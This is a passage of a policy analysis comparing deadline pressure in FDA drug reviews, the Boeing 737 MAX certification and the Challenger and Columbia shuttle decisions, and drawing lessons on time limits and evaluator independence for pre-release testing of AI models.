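Reviewers also seem to hurry before dates that no law or target sets. Cohen, Gurun and Li studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, while the other months averaged 7.4% each. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Official targets cannot easily explain this, because they differ between countries and run from the date of each application. An annual quota doesn't explain the American figures either, since the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

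Cohen and colleagues think that regulators try to finish pending reviews before a natural break, such as the end of the year. The agency approved especially many drugs in December when it had approved few earlier in the year. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of harmful effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review, which counts against the idea that agencies leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. American companies also did not seem to time their applications for a December decision.

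Reports of harmful effects are an imperfect measure, because doctors miss many cases and a widely used drug attracts more reports than a rarely used one. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this is a rough calculation that leaves out the patients whom the drugs helped. They accept that the surges could even do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious. Even then, it would make little sense to relax the standard only for drugs reviewed in December. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before final approval.

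### What faster review was worth

Slow review also harms patients who die or stay ill while an effective drug waits for approval. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to compare this harm with the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that faster access under the 1992 Act and its first renewal saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The lowest estimate of the benefit is therefore about 2.5 times the highest estimate of the harm.

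Philipson and colleagues call the 56,000 an extreme upper bound because it rests on the assumptions that the Act caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But the estimate covers only withdrawn drugs, so it omits any harm to patients from drugs that stayed on sale with an unsafe dose or a missing warning.

This finding does not contradict Carpenter's, because faster review can save many lives overall even if reviewers make some poor decisions in the last few weeks before each deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of deadlines may have outweighed the harms. The Act also brought in money. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and more reviewers can finish sooner without doing less work on each drug. An estimate for the whole programme therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the deadlines.

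### Priority vouchers and reviews of one to two months

In 2025 the FDA, under commissioner Marty Makary, began the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual six-month target for priority drugs. Companies qualified if their products matched one of five national priorities (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). They also got closer contact with the agency, review by a multidisciplinary council of experts, and a rolling review, in which the FDA starts reading parts of an application before the rest is ready. Because some of the work could happen before the one to two months began, the saving in review time is smaller than the difference between the two targets.

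Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). At a public hearing, companies suggested improvements, while several other speakers criticised the programme (RAPS, *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*). Some of the criticism was about fairness rather than speed, with experts repeatedly questioning how the FDA chose the winners (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*).

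The agency awarded 22 vouchers, none of them after Makary left in May 2026. By November it had quietly shelved the programme, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). But the health department maintained that the pilot was continuing.

Nobody can yet tell whether these reviews were less safe. Safety problems with new treatments typically emerge about four years after approval, so most problems with drugs approved in 2026 would not appear until around 2030. The sample is also very small. Even if the FDA approved all 22 drugs, a 5% rate of serious problems would affect about one drug and a 15% rate about three, and chance could easily produce that difference.

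The 1992 Act had combined deadlines with money for more reviewers, but the voucher programme began in the year of a mass exodus of staff from the FDA. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A much shorter review with fewer people leaves little time to investigate an unexpected finding.

### Why a cap and a floor can have opposite effects

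The drug evidence supports only the limited conclusion that a fixed end date can itself compress a review. Suppose a government tester needs 25 days with an AI model and expects to receive it 30 days before launch, but it arrives ten days late. If the launch date stays fixed, the tester has only 20 days and must drop or rush some tests. A 25-day minimum that starts when the model arrives would instead protect the testing time by moving the launch back five days.

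The "up to 30 days" of access in the American arrangement is a cap, so it resembles the FDA's target more than a minimum testing period. But a drug company has usually spent years on compulsory trials before the FDA's review period starts, whereas an AI developer may have tested its model for only a few weeks. An FDA reviewer who needs more time can also miss the target and keep the drug off the market, while under OpenAI's proposal a developer could release its model as soon as CAISI missed the deadline. That would put more pressure on CAISI to finish than the FDA's target puts on its reviewers.

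These studies give a reason to be careful with caps on review time, but none of them tests a minimum, so they do not show that a minimum number of days would make AI developers test better. Drug trials take years because researchers need that long to see whether patients improve or suffer side effects, not because a law specifies a number of days.

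## Schedule pressure in the 737 MAX and space shuttle programmes

The FDA's reviewers worked towards their own target dates, but in the next three cases the pressure came from the schedule of the company or agency that wanted to fly. All three ended in fatal accidents, and the investigations that followed recorded the internal decisions in unusual detail. The cases can show how schedule pressure weakens a safety review, but not how often, because Boeing and NASA have also met many tight schedules without an accident.

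### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, an airliner with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft for later in the decade. In the spring of 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August, Boeing had instead announced what became the 737 MAX, a version of its 1960s-era 737 with new engines. An analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for a new design.

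These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements therefore call for caution, but many of its factual findings are based on Boeing's own emails, minutes and presentations.

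The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Southwest eventually ordered 200 aircraft and took options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing up to $391 million. The programme's chief engineer told investigators that avoiding the requirement was a "design objective".

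MCAS threatened that goal. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. That August, the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

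Boeing also cut testing to save money. In 2012 it removed 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have broken anything, and it considered cutting 8,000 hours from work in an engineering simulator. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. It is unclear whether the lost hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS, but Boeing already had a serious warning from a simulator session in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

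### A five-year review that Boeing's staff largely carried out

Amodei has compared AI testing with the FAA's work. The 737 MAX had to pass a mandatory FAA review, which took more than five years, from Boeing's application in January 2012 to certification in March 2017. But the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

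About 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf across the company's aircraft, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid and supervised these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". One authorised employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 another raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that they never reached the FAA.

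On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. All 189 people on board died. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it fly while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in much the same way, killing 157 people and raising the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

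Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, as a draft FAA review had concluded a month before the second crash. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the system for approving aircraft was flawed. Both positions can be right, but the committee's is more worrying because it means the review could fail without anyone breaking a rule.

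Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it used both sensors and did not activate repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended the simulator training it had spent years avoiding. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head in 2019, accepted that MCAS should have counted as safety-critical.

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing updated an old aircraft and resisted simulator training. It explains less well why Boeing relied on one sensor, which the committee attributes to mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing also did not always put the schedule first. In May 2017, just before the first delivery to an airline, it suspended MAX flights because of possibly defective engine parts, although it still made the delivery within a week.

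### Challenger and the reversed burden of proof

NASA had promised that the space shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required many flights. One early plan called for a launch every week. In 1985 its target was 24 launches a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that even the nine missions of 1985 had strained the system and that NASA could not have managed the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. NASA also had commitments to customers waiting for it to launch their satellites.

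Crew training was the last step in preparing for each shuttle flight, so delays in earlier steps left less time for it. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the Rogers Commission that someone would soon have had to demand a postponement because a crew was not ready. AI testing also loses time when a developer finishes a model late but keeps its launch date.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA about the next day's launch. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, records that the engineers had been discussing problems with these joints for years. Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C).

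Managers at Marshall, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the evidence and asked for a reassessment. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. His remark suggests that the schedule mattered that night because, although a one-day delay would have done little harm, a general limit of 53°F could have held up launches every winter.

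Thiokol asked for about five minutes to confer privately and took around half an hour. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, the company then said its temperature data were "inconclusive" and it therefore recommended a launch. Its managers had overruled its engineers, who still objected. The next morning, at about 36°F (2°C), a joint in the right booster leaked hot gas. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

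A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was safe to fly, so inconclusive evidence should have stopped the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that this time they had to prove that launching was unsafe. They could not, because nobody had enough data on O-rings at those temperatures. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal to treat "insufficient evidence" as a formal result of an AI evaluation addresses the same problem.

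NASA's rules required a readiness review before every flight, and its senior managers could have called off the launch. But the managers who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call with Thiokol, and none sat on the team that ran the countdown. Marshall had placed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 because of damage to the O-rings, but Mulloy could waive it and did so for each flight that followed.

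Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by holding to its first recommendation. But it depended on NASA for a large contract, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

### Columbia and the February 2004 target

Seventeen years later NASA was again working towards a launch date, 19 February 2004, this time for Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. According to the accident report, as quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (2003), the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" over the station's costs and delays. NASA's new managers thought an on-time launch would prove that their approach worked, and dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet.

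The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the launch date an "artificial requirement" that had caused intense schedule pressure. NASA had sent its managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Asked about schedule pressure from the space station programme, board member Wallace brought up the screen saver and said there was a line between building morale and applying a subtle form of pressure, according to a transcript published on SpaceRef.

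Columbia's last mission, launched on 16 January 2003, was a research flight that did not visit the station, so the target affected it less directly. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam had fallen from another shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of its boosters. NASA's managers decided not to classify this as an anomaly. That classification would normally have required them to resolve the problem before flying again, which could have delayed Node 2. When foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, engineers asked for pictures of the damage from military or intelligence cameras, but the mission's managers did not pursue the requests. The wing failed as Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

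The board found that engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have been establishing that it was safe. It concluded that NASA had taken on more and more risk in small steps to stay on schedule, but did not claim that the Node 2 date alone had caused the accident.

The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there had been schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a great deal (quoted in Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). Accounts of OpenAI's testing in 2025 differed similarly, with a senior manager describing a good balance and testers describing a rush. Gehman's experience is a reason to ask the people who run the tests about pressure. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had often mentioned the February date in public. When a reporter asked whether he felt accountable for the accident,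 he answered "Absolutely", according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003).

### Vaughan on the gradual acceptance of risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that schedule pressure is too simple an explanation for the Challenger disaster, and that NASA's managers did not knowingly risk lives to save time. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied it and decided that the remaining safety margin was adequate, and NASA flew the shuttle again. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more normal, until NASA was accepting damage that its original design rules did not allow. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

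The timing supports her. NASA began accepting damaged O-rings when it was flying only two missions a year, long before the rush of 1985. Foam had also been falling off the fuel tank since the first flight. But her theory also includes schedule pressure. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* lists production pressures, deference to hierarchy and rule-following among the features of NASA's culture that she holds responsible.

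Vaughan's account fits the years before Challenger better than the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers warned of the danger. The Columbia board's adoption of much of her argument is not independent support, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report.

If she is right, extra time helps only when someone uses it to question what the organisation has already accepted. A team used to slightly worse results with every release could approve the next one after 30 days of testing as easily as after three. The European Code's exemption for models similar to an earlier one could partly allow this.

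### Did the reforms hold?

The Rogers Commission told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the instruction and the agency's response. This reform largely held. The shuttles stayed on the ground for 32 months, and NASA never again flew more than eight missions in a year. However, even with the lower flight rate, managers later fixed on a single date for Node 2. NASA also created a new safety office at headquarters, but the Columbia board found that the office lacked direct authority over safety in the shuttle programme, which still paid for much of its own safety work.

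After the Columbia accident, the board wanted an independent technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA set one up in 2005 but soon reorganised it.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. The objections had reached the person who made the decision, which had not happened before the Challenger launch in 1986. But Griffin, who had the final say, also had to finish the station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010.

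The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the risk had fallen. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. This requirement would have made it much harder for Boeing to play down MCAS. The FAA must also approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. The Act also limits what the agency can delegate when a design has new safety-critical features.

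The results so far are mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still punish them through decisions about pay and furloughs. A month earlier, a door plug had blown off a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing had left out four bolts. Although the Act mainly covers certification rather than manufacturing, the accident cast doubt on how much Boeing's habits had changed.

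More encouragingly, the FAA responded to that accident by limiting production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and it did not raise the limit until October 2025. For almost two years, Boeing could not respond to competition from Airbus by building faster. None of the proposals for reviewing AI models before release would give a regulator such direct control over a developer's pace.

Congress was less firm about the deadline it had set. The 2020 Act gave Boeing two years to certify new models without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. When it became clear that two versions of the MAX would miss the deadline, Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel one of them. In December 2022 Congress exempted both in return for other safety improvements. Boeing reasonably argued that pilots are safer when every MAX has a similar cockpit, but manufacturers also learned that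 Congress may relax a safety deadline if enough orders depend on it.

### Who could stop the work

| | 737 MAX | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was review mandatory? | Yes, by law | Yes, under NASA's own rules | Yes, under NASA's own rules |
| Who controlled the schedule? | Boeing | NASA, with commitments to customers | NASA's leadership, under political pressure |
| Who could stop it? | The FAA, or Boeing itself | NASA's senior managers; in practice, probably Thiokol | NASA's shuttle managers |
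| Who had concerns? | Some Boeing engineers and test pilots | Thiokol's engineers | NASA's engineers |
| Why did the concerns not stop it? | Colleagues discounted them or did not pass them on | Thiokol's managers overruled them | Managers demanded proof of danger |

In each case the people with the strongest doubts lacked the authority to stop the work, and those with that authority either faced a deadline or relied on others who did. The FAA was the most independent of the reviewers, but it depended on Boeing's employees for most of its checks and nearly all its information. Thiokol needed NASA's business, and NASA's safety staff got much of their funding from the programme they were supposed to oversee.

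A minimum testing period would not have solved this problem. The FAA had five years to review the MAX, and another 30 days would have made no difference while Boeing kept the test pilot's result to itself. Mandatory review was not enough when the reviewer depended on the organisation facing the deadline. For AI, this matters most when a developer pays its evaluators, decides what they see and approves what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under some of these conditions, since OpenAI had to approve its report.

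An independent reviewer still needs enough time, though, which Apollo did not have with Claude Opus 4.6.
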